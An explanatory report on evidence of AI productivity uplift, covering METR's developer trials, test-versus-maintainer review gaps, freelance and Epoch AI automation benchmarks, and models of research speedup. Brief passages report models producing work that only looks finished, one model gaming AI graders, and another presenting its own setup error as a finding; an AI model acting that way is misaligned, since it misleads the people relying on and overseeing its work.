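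Developers also reported their own hours, and the trial could not be blinded because they knew whether they were using AI. METR checked these hours against the recordings and found a similar slowdown with other measures of time. Unconscious bias in the developers' reports would probably have favoured AI, because they believed it made them faster.

The result conflicts less with benchmarks from the same period than it first appears to. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes, while the tasks in the trial took two hours on average. Those times were also for developers who knew the code, and a skilled newcomer might have needed several times as long. On METR's scale, the model should therefore have failed most of these tasks when working alone. A developer who gave it a task and then had to repair or discard the output could easily lose time.

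A trial at the Boston Consulting Group instead tested people working outside their field. *Generative AI and the temporary upskilling of knowledge workers*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covers 573 consultants who were not data scientists and did not write code in their jobs. According to a Japanese news report from Head Topics, *AIでドーピングしたコンサルの実力は 使わない人材との能力差、BCG約500人で検証 Nature系列誌*, the experiment randomly assigned training and tools. One group got ChatGPT with GPT-4 and lessons in prompting, and the other got lessons in using search engines and technical question-and-answer sites. Each consultant then did two of three tasks, which were preparing data with Python, finding errors in a statistical analysis and working out how to predict football results. The researchers had made the tasks too hard to complete by simply passing them to the AI.

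The consultants with ChatGPT did better than those without it on all three tasks. This fits METR's finding that AI helps most where people know least, although the trial measured the quality of the answers rather than the time they took. There was no sign that the consultants with ChatGPT had learned anything they could use later without AI. They were also more likely than the others to expect GPT-4 to solve problems that it can't solve. Some of the researchers worked for the consulting group or for OpenAI. The paper appeared in 2026 but tested a model from 2023, so it doesn't show how much current models would help the same people.

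### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing. It kept the main design, in which developers described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The experiment had 57 developers, ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The 47 new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some small or recent. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become popular since the first trial.

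Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* on 24 February 2026, but warned that they were unreliable. METR (2026) reported "a speedup of -18%" for returning developers and one of -4% for new recruits. These figures are changes in time taken, so the negative values mean that both groups were somewhat faster with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Uplift (interval) |
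|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both intervals from the follow-up include zero effect. The estimate for returning developers differed greatly from the first trial's, but it came from only ten people. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an "18% productivity boost". The posts quoted the more favourable of the two estimates without its interval or METR's warning. They also equated time saved with productivity gained, although 18% less time would mean 22% more work per hour.

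The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. A growing share refused to do half of their tasks without it, even for pay and on projects they chose themselves, so the trial lost the people who expected most from AI. Among the developers who did join, 30% to 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

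A trial can miss a large effect if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the other five. All ten take 20 hours without AI and 12.5 hours with it, an uplift of 1.6. If the developer withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find an uplift of 1, even if researchers time the rest accurately.

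Even after tasks were randomly assigned, developers were less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, leaving them out made the average time without AI too low and made AI look less useful than it was.

Agents also made it hard to say how long a task took. For example, a developer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and do something else during the 40 minutes the agent runs. If the task would have taken 50 minutes by hand, the uplift is 1 when measured by elapsed time and 5 when measured by the time the developer spent on it.

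Even accurate times would not have shown how much AI helped. Some developers said they now chose different kinds of tasks to suit the agents. Others said the quality of the finished work, such as the code itself or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they had AI. Work that takes the same amount of time can therefore differ in value. In a survey that May, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and gains in value.

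METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the speedup for these developers, and that AI was likely speeding them up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It called the data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The pay cut makes the results harder to interpret, since some people may have stayed away because of the money rather than because AI had become indispensable.

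The refusals are weak evidence that AI speeds up work. Developers in the first trial had also been sure that AI saved them time, and they were wrong. People might insist on AI because it makes work faster or more pleasant, or because they overrate it. METR's interviews suggest that developers expected AI to make them faster, but only measurements could show whether those expectations had become accurate.

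### Differences between tasks and between developers

METR published the data, which let others look for signs of what the selection had removed. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI reduced the time taken by 6% across all developers. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the others.

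Developers' expectations therefore seem to have been somewhat informative. If the tasks they had high expectations for gained more in the trial, the tasks they withheld probably would have gained more too, which supports METR's view that its estimates were too low. But the difference was modest, and the analysis was exploratory. TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks, chose one that produced a large contrast, and gave no confidence intervals.

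A second model estimated an effect for each developer. The largest was a 25% reduction in time, an uplift of 1.33. Such models pull each person's estimate towards the group average, especially when that person completed few tasks, so that luck does not produce extreme values. This makes the 25% more trustworthy than a simple comparison of one developer's times, but real differences between people may be larger than the model estimates.

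TFD also roughly estimated the effect of tasks and developers that the trial might have missed. It assumed that half of each were missing. It gave the missing tasks the extra time saving seen on tasks with high expectations, and the missing developers the time saving of the fastest person in the sample. Under these assumptions, AI reduced the time taken by 20%, an uplift of 1.25. TFD chose assumptions that favoured AI and did not present the figure as a best guess.

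The reanalysis makes moderate corrections look reasonable, but the figure is not an upper limit because the calculation uses only effects observed in the trial. Cutting a task from 20 hours to 2 saves 90% of the time, far more than any average in the data. If developers withheld many such tasks, the true saving could be well above 20%.

### Comparing two models on the same task

METR considered several replacements for its design, each with a drawback. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept work without AI, but they would cost more. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from withholding particular tasks. But volunteers would be harder to find, since half would lose AI altogether, and the differences between people would make the result less precise. METR also considered giving everyone the same task, as the Copilot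 trial had done.

METR tried a version of this last design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further for a particular purpose.

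This design avoids the worst problems of the follow-up. Participants don't have to give up AI, so enthusiasts have less reason to stay away, and no one can withhold a task because there is only one. The measured time includes only the participant's active work, so an agent running in the background doesn't make the measurement less reliable, as it did before. The script's running time also provides an objective score.

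Participants with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so the newer model made them about 8/4.4 = 1.8 times as fast. This speedup is relative to an older model, so it can't be compared with the 2025 figure of 0.84, which was relative to working without AI.

METR would need to know how much Opus 4.6 helps on the same task to connect the two kinds of figure. If people with Opus 4.6 were twice as fast as people without AI, people with Fable 5 would be about 3.6 times as fast as people without AI. That figure would be 1.8 if Opus 4.6 made no difference, and 1.5 if it slowed people down as much as the tools of early 2025 did. The pilot's results are compatible with all three possibilities.

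A factor of 1.8 in time also doesn't mean that the Fable 5 group's script ran 1.8 times as fast. The first improvements to a program are usually easier than later ones, so progress tends to slow over a working day. Once it has slowed, a slightly better script corresponds to hours of additional work. The factor could therefore have been quite different if METR had stopped the comparison after two hours or let it run for a week.

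The task probably favours AI. Like most benchmark problems, making a program run faster has a result that a computer can check and involves no decisions about what to study. Participants also lacked long experience with the script, unlike the developers in the 2025 trial, whose familiarity with their projects was one reason AI helped them so little. METR presents the work as a pilot of the method, in a series of notes that get less review than its research posts, so the factor of 1.8 is a first estimate for one task rather than a measure of how much faster research has become.

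## Why does work that passes the test often fall short in use?

An automatic test usually checks only whether a program gives the right output for chosen inputs. The people who maintain the program also need code they can understand, documentation, and tests that warn them when a later change breaks something. They may have requirements that nobody wrote down, or think the feature isn't worth adding at all. The gap is smaller for a script that is supposed to run faster, because its running time captures most of what matters.

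Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this happens partly because open-source developers write tests to check one particular change. To find out whether tests more often reject valid solutions or pass flawed ones, people have to review the same code that the tests scored.

### A function that passed its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an agent's work on stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code. The library needed a function that extracts part of a text by counting characters as a reader sees them. Computers often store one visible character as several units. An emoji of a family of four, for example, combines four figures, and the function must not split them.

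The agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a function that passed all 26 tests from the human solution. METR considered the two versions functionally identical but found four faults in the agent's submission. It lacked adequate tests, its documentation fell short of the project's standards, it broke the formatting rules, and its code was needlessly long. The agent didn't use the library's existing function for counting visible characters, and it added unnecessary input checks. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these faults.

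These faults don't affect what the function does today, but they make later work harder, because a library of that size becomes difficult to maintain if every function does its own counting.

The instructions for another stdlib-js task described a function that performs an operation on each element of an array, but did not specify what it should return. The human version returned nothing, while the agent's returned the array. The two also treated empty positions differently. The tests covered neither point, and METR's reviewer wasn't sure which behaviour was right. Such questions can't be detected from a passing score, and someone who knows the project has to settle them.

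### Tests against reviewers

These were two of 18 tasks that METR took from its 2025 trial, in which developers were slower with AI. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes.

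| Problem | Share of the 11 submissions that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Except for the one in the first row, the problems were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed. Four submissions are far too few for precise percentages, but they show no sign that code that passes is better documented or tidier. The formatting errors are surprising because METR had told the agent to run the project's own formatting checks.

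METR estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes for the submissions that had passed. Both figures are well below 1.3 hours, but with an average repair, the agent's draft saves time only if instructing the agent, reading its code and finding what is wrong take less than about 36 minutes. METR's reviewers also had the finished human solution for comparison, which a developer would not have. Such small savings could easily turn into losses, which helps to explain the slowdown in the trial.

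The comparison was small, METR's staff judged the work, and both projects have stricter standards than most software. In METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the reviewers were maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it adds it to the project.

METR recruited four maintainers from three projects that account for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Five models from mid-2024 to late 2025, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, had each attempted all 95. Of these 475 attempts, 265 (56%) passed the automatic tests. The maintainers reviewed the passing attempts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written the code. They also reviewed 31 changes that had failed, and found that the tests had rejected a valid repair on only one of 27 issues. On these issues,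 then, the tests were much more often too lenient than too strict.

Maintainers disagree with each other, and their standards change over time. To allow for this, METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and they accepted 68%. They would have merged about 21% of all the AI's attempts, 35 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Dividing by 68% to adjust for this baseline raises the 21% to about 31%, and METR puts the average gap after the adjustment at 24 points. Even then, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed.

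The study favoured the AI in some ways. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests and removed stray debugging files from the agents' work. But the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their code after a review, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems.

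### Freelance projects

Programming has unusually many ready-made tests. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced a benchmark of paid freelance work in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Simple tests cannot score most of this work. The benchmark has 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale AI, which developed the index with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, says the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours.

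Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional produced for the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the agent's work at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5% (6 of the 240 projects). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from less than eight months later: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5.

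That rise is partly due to the testers improving the conditions. Agents now have up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticises each draft the way a demanding client would, and the first revises it. The budget is $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. These are reasonable choices for finding out what a model can do, but they make the earlier and later rates hard to compare.

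One brief asked for a floor plan of a home and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of producing it from its 3D model of the room, which was crude and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have been satisfied until they tried to use the model.

An automatic judge would have to open the right program and inspect the geometry to catch this. The testers built such a judge from an AI agent and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, between two and three times the rates for human judges. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help compare models, but not estimate how often a client would accept their work.

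Developers could use AI judges to train models on tasks that have no automatic test, and METR suggested in 2025 that the gap between tests and human review might close if such judges work well. But a judge that misses faults would reward work that only looks finished. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, and often misjudges what the user wanted. These are impressions from the days after the model's release, not measurements.

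The freelance results also complicate the idea of a time horizon, because outside programming, how long a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. On METR's programming tasks, models succeed less often when the task takes people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the freelance projects. Models fail at some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, and take minutes to complete others that would take a person hours.

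### Epoch AI's own work

Few freelance projects resemble AI research. Epoch AI's work is closer, since its staff plan experiments, analyse data and write about trends in AI. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to hand some of his own tasks to AI models. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* counts a task as complete only if he would want to use the result. The models failed every task he tried. When asked to move an article from Google Docs to two websites, an agent moved part of the text but had trouble with the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do his whole job by the end of 2026, though only very slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

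In October, Epoch AI expanded the exercise by giving six models 11 tasks from its regular work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI could have left a task to a model only if the model scored 100%, and it would have rejected or sent back every result.

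A model can do most of a job correctly and still hardly ever deliver a finished one, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to replacing the staff. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements and a model meets each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all ten is p^10, which is about 1% when p is 65%, 35% when p is 90%, and 60% when p is 95%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real failures tend to come in groups. But they show why the share of acceptable work might rise suddenly after years near zero.

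The requirements also differ in difficulty. Models often proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra didn't recognise its mistake and presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do.

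An error like that is worse than poor formatting. When code fails a test, the problem is obvious, but this experiment ran and produced numbers that led to a false conclusion. A reader would notice the error only by examining the setup, which might take as much time as the experiment had saved. Fable 5.1 made a more obvious mistake when Epoch AI asked it for a graphic in Epoch's house style. Despite having many examples to learn from, it produced a cluttered chart, whereas a human designer made a simple one.

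In November Epoch AI tested six newer models on real tasks from its work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Fable 5.2 had just made large gains on benchmarks, scoring 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

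Some benchmark scores look better because they give credit for unfinished work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that OpenAI used such a score to advertise GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 on a test of professional assignments. Partial credit is useful for comparing models that all fail, but an employer who wants to stop checking the work needs to know how often it is entirely right.

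### Research questions without an answer key

Research adds a further difficulty, because nobody knows the right result in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues ran two case studies that gave agents questions from unpublished research. The agents did the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results. Because the research was unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training, and the original authors knew the questions better than any outside reviewer could. However, they may have preferred their own approach, and two case studies can't establish how often such work fails.

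An August 2026 study of Anthropic's automated researchers had a very different outcome. The agents mitigated all ten of their target alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves against its developers' intentions. The problem was already clear, and agents can try one remedy after another if they can measure whether the unwanted behaviour becomes rarer. Deciding which failure deserves attention, or whether a remedy only hides it from the measurement, takes more judgement. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but the second is evidence that agents can do some useful research.

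OpenAI's results on its own research tasks fall between these cases. In October 2026, agents completed about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. OpenAI's researchers had already chosen and defined those tasks, so the results give little evidence about whether agents can find such tasks themselves.

### Is the shortfall closing or moving?

The shortfall has been shrinking on any fixed set of tasks. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is too large to be due to chance. In METR's maintainer study, faults also became less serious from one Claude model to the next. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected changes now worked and were just badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

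The data support a gap between benchmark scores and acceptance by maintainers in every project, but it is less certain whether that gap is widening or narrowing. METR found that the acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, which would mean a widening gap. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the gap narrowed.

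People also move on to harder tasks as models improve. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If every task that AI masters is removed, the test will always include tasks that AI fails, however much work it has taken over. Counting the removed task as fully complete would have raised the leaders' average from 65% over 11 tasks to 68% over 12. Removing one task makes little difference, but removing mastered tasks for several years could hide most of the progress.

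The remaining faults are also becoming harder to describe. Mollick (2026), an early user of Fable 5.2, found in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that its weaknesses were no longer simple errors or invented facts. The failed experiment at Epoch AI fits this finding. Checking for such faults takes more expertise than correcting a missing comma or a broken function, so the time people spend on review may not fall as fast as the number of mistakes.

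Work that falls short of an employee's can still be valuable to someone who can correct it. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's first externally released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model can reach that threshold by assisting researchers and still fail Epoch AI's standard, which requires work that needs no correction. The model's effect on research then depends on how much of their day researchers spend defining tasks and correcting results.

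## Do faster individuals make faster research?

A researcher who writes code in a tenth of the time still has to decide what to study, wait for experiments and check the results. Amdahl's law shows how much these other tasks limit the overall gain. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share, and the same reasoning applies to people's work.

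### The part that stays slow

Suppose a piece of work takes a week without AI, and AI makes a share p of it s times as fast. That share now takes p/s of a week and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the uplift is:

uplift = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half of a week's work is coding and AI makes coding ten times as fast, the work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, an uplift of 1.8. Coding a hundred times as fast would raise the uplift only to 1.98. It can never exceed 2, because the other half of the work still takes half a week.

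| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Uplift if that share goes 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Once AI is fast, extending it to more of the work matters more than making it faster still. For example, some staff estimates of productivity go as high as a twelvefold speedup. If that speedup applied to about 55% of the work and nothing else changed, the whole would go about twice as fast, because 1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/12) is about 2. The 55% is an assumption chosen to produce a doubling, not a measured share.

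Large speedups on individual tasks can produce only modest gains overall. METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. These estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the time staff actually spent, but they covered only tasks on which staff used the agent. If such tasks had made up a quarter of someone's job, even a 13-fold speedup on them would have made that person only 1.3 times as fast overall.

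### When people change what they do

In Amdahl's law, p is the share of time that the work AI speeds up took before AI, and the list of tasks stays the same. In practice, people do more of the tasks that have become faster. Suppose a researcher spent half the week coding before AI and still does, although coding is now ten times as fast. The old week's work would now take 0.55 of a week, an uplift of 1.8. But the work they now do in a week would have taken 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 weeks without AI, which suggests an uplift of 5.5.

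The larger figure is too high if the extra code is worth less than the old code, which is likely, since the researcher didn't think the extra code was worth writing before. Kwa uses the economist Tom Cunningham's term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy. His examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The smaller figure is too low if any of the extra code is useful.

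Economists describe how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra shoes of one kind are useless. Inputs with a σ below 1 are complements, and those with a σ above 1 are substitutes, like butter and margarine. If people divide their time so as to get the most research done, the uplift is:

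uplift = (p × s^(σ−1) + (1 − p))^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes s^p. The table applies the formula to the same researcher, with p = 0.5 and s = 10.

| σ between coding and other work | Share of time spent coding with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 1.5 | 76% | 4.3 |

The same coding speedup can therefore produce very different gains in research. Measuring how researchers divide their time would narrow the range of plausible gains, provided they choose tasks for their research value rather than for fun or to impress a manager.

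### From code to finished software

Software development allows a partial test because it leaves records of both code and finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, using their public activity and Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many developers in the same year may have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

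The table gives the combined effect, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, of autocomplete, agents that developers supervise as they work, and agents that work on their own. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
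| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline from row to row to human bottlenecks, because people have to review, combine and approve the code at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At that elasticity, if a stage depends equally on incoming code and human effort, unlimited code would raise its output by only 26% with human effort unchanged. This limit is lower than Amdahl's factor of 2 because the calculation assumes that people don't move the time they save to the next stage.

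Some of the decline may have other causes. The figure for lines probably overstates the work done, because AI code tends to be longer. A release with twice as many improvements still counts as one release. The multiples are averages of each developer's percentage change, so occasional programmers count as much as full-time ones. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

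A burst of activity around the time of adoption could also have inflated the results, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, which packages software to run on different machines, was followed by a 23% rise, far less than the 109% for supervised agents. They also checked four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them.

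A company can remove some of these bottlenecks by reorganising. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

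That increase includes changes that affected everybody at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months for other developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Only about 12% came at once when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

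The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. This fits METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed down developers working on large, mature projects.

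Review became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

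The company therefore gained speed partly by having people check less. In an AI laboratory, less checking would widen the oversight gap that Chan and colleagues describe, but measuring merged code would capture only the extra output. The proportion of pull requests that undid earlier ones didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. However, He and colleagues had no data on defects that surfaced later or on how hard the code would be to maintain.

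Their company had unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, so they consider the result closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Neither study covers AI research, where the final product is a better model or method and a team may need weeks of computing to test an idea.

### What Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implies

Kwa tried to infer the gain in research from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported. He started from the amount of code because it reflects both how fast people code and how much of their time they choose to spend coding.

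If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and each took half the time before AI, researchers could use at most twice as much code, because even instant coding would only double the time left for other work. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that extra code can partly replace other research work, or that much of the new code adds little. Kwa's argument depends on the first explanation.

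In his simplest model, the uplift is M^β, where M is the factor by which code output rises and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8 ≈ 2.83. The result hardly changes when he varies how well code substitutes for other work.

| σ between coding and other work | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Share of time spent coding now | Uplift |
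|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Two effects nearly cancel out. When code is a poor substitute for other work, people spend less time on it, so an eightfold increase in output requires a very large coding speedup, which frees a lot of time for the rest of the job. A smaller speedup is enough when code is a good substitute, because people then spend most of their time on it. Kwa considers a speedup above 23x implausible, which rules out σ below 0.5.

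Demirer and colleagues found a lower elasticity, 0.25, although they measured something slightly different. With 0.25, Kwa's model gives an absurd coding speedup of about 270 but still an uplift of about 2.5. His conclusion therefore depends less on substitution than on β and the value of the new code.

Kwa set β at 50% because that was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable. If coding had taken a third of the time before AI, the uplift would be exactly 2, and at a quarter it would be 1.7. He acknowledges that a more thorough analysis should vary this share.

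He did test what happens if AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, such as the code for a large experiment. The uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. It could fall further if AI also makes code longer. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who had some tasks that allowed AI and some that didn't wrote about 1.83 times as many lines on the tasks that allowed it, with an interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 gives a factor of 4.4 and an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

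Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the rise. Output per contributor was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and it reached 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. In his experience, the models behind the later increases were not much wordier than earlier ones. But a growing amount of the code could still work and have little value. His colleague Nate Rush thinks AI code may be 1.5 times as long and about half of it may be worth very little, which would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code as before. In the simplest model, that gives an uplift of only 1.6.

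The GitHub results suggest that the discount could be larger still, since 17.3 times as many lines went with 1.3 times as many releases. If the same relationship held at Anthropic, eight times as much code would yield only about 1.2 times as much finished work. The comparison is crude, because Anthropic's staff are professionals working towards shared goals and many GitHub users are hobbyists, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the value of the extra lines.

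How much research sped up also depends on who wrote the code. Anthropic counts everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, which can include people who build products. Kwa notes that research would have sped up less if the gains were concentrated in jobs outside research.

The gain could also be larger, because Kwa assumed that AI does nothing for the rest of the job. If it made that part 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. His central estimate is about 2.5. A real gain seems likely, because the code would have to be very long or nearly worthless to cancel out an eightfold rise, but the line count alone can't establish that the gain is above 2. Rush, who finds a doubling plausible, objects mainly to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single measure.

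### Can researchers make up for scarce computing power?

Even a researcher who is 2.5 times as fast may have to wait for chips. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and faster coding doesn't supply the computing power, or compute, that this takes. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that combines the two:

research speed = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

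If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling research speed requires an uplift of 3.52. This may explain why Anthropic put its acceleration "well short of" a doubling in April 2026 even though Kwa estimated that its researchers had become more than twice as fast.

Compute is also growing. Kwa calculates that if a laboratory got eight times as much compute in two years while its researcher uplift reached 3.52, progress would be 5.1 times as fast. AI would have contributed only a factor of 2 of that, just enough to reach a threshold like Anthropic's. The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that new ideas become harder to find as methods improve.

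Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, so extra labour always helps but yields less and less. People who expect compute to be a bottleneck think the true value is lower. They argue that even clever researchers eventually have to test their ideas in large experiments, because results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Others argue that better researchers waste fewer experiments, because they can choose more promising ideas, design tests more carefully and try things out on small models first.

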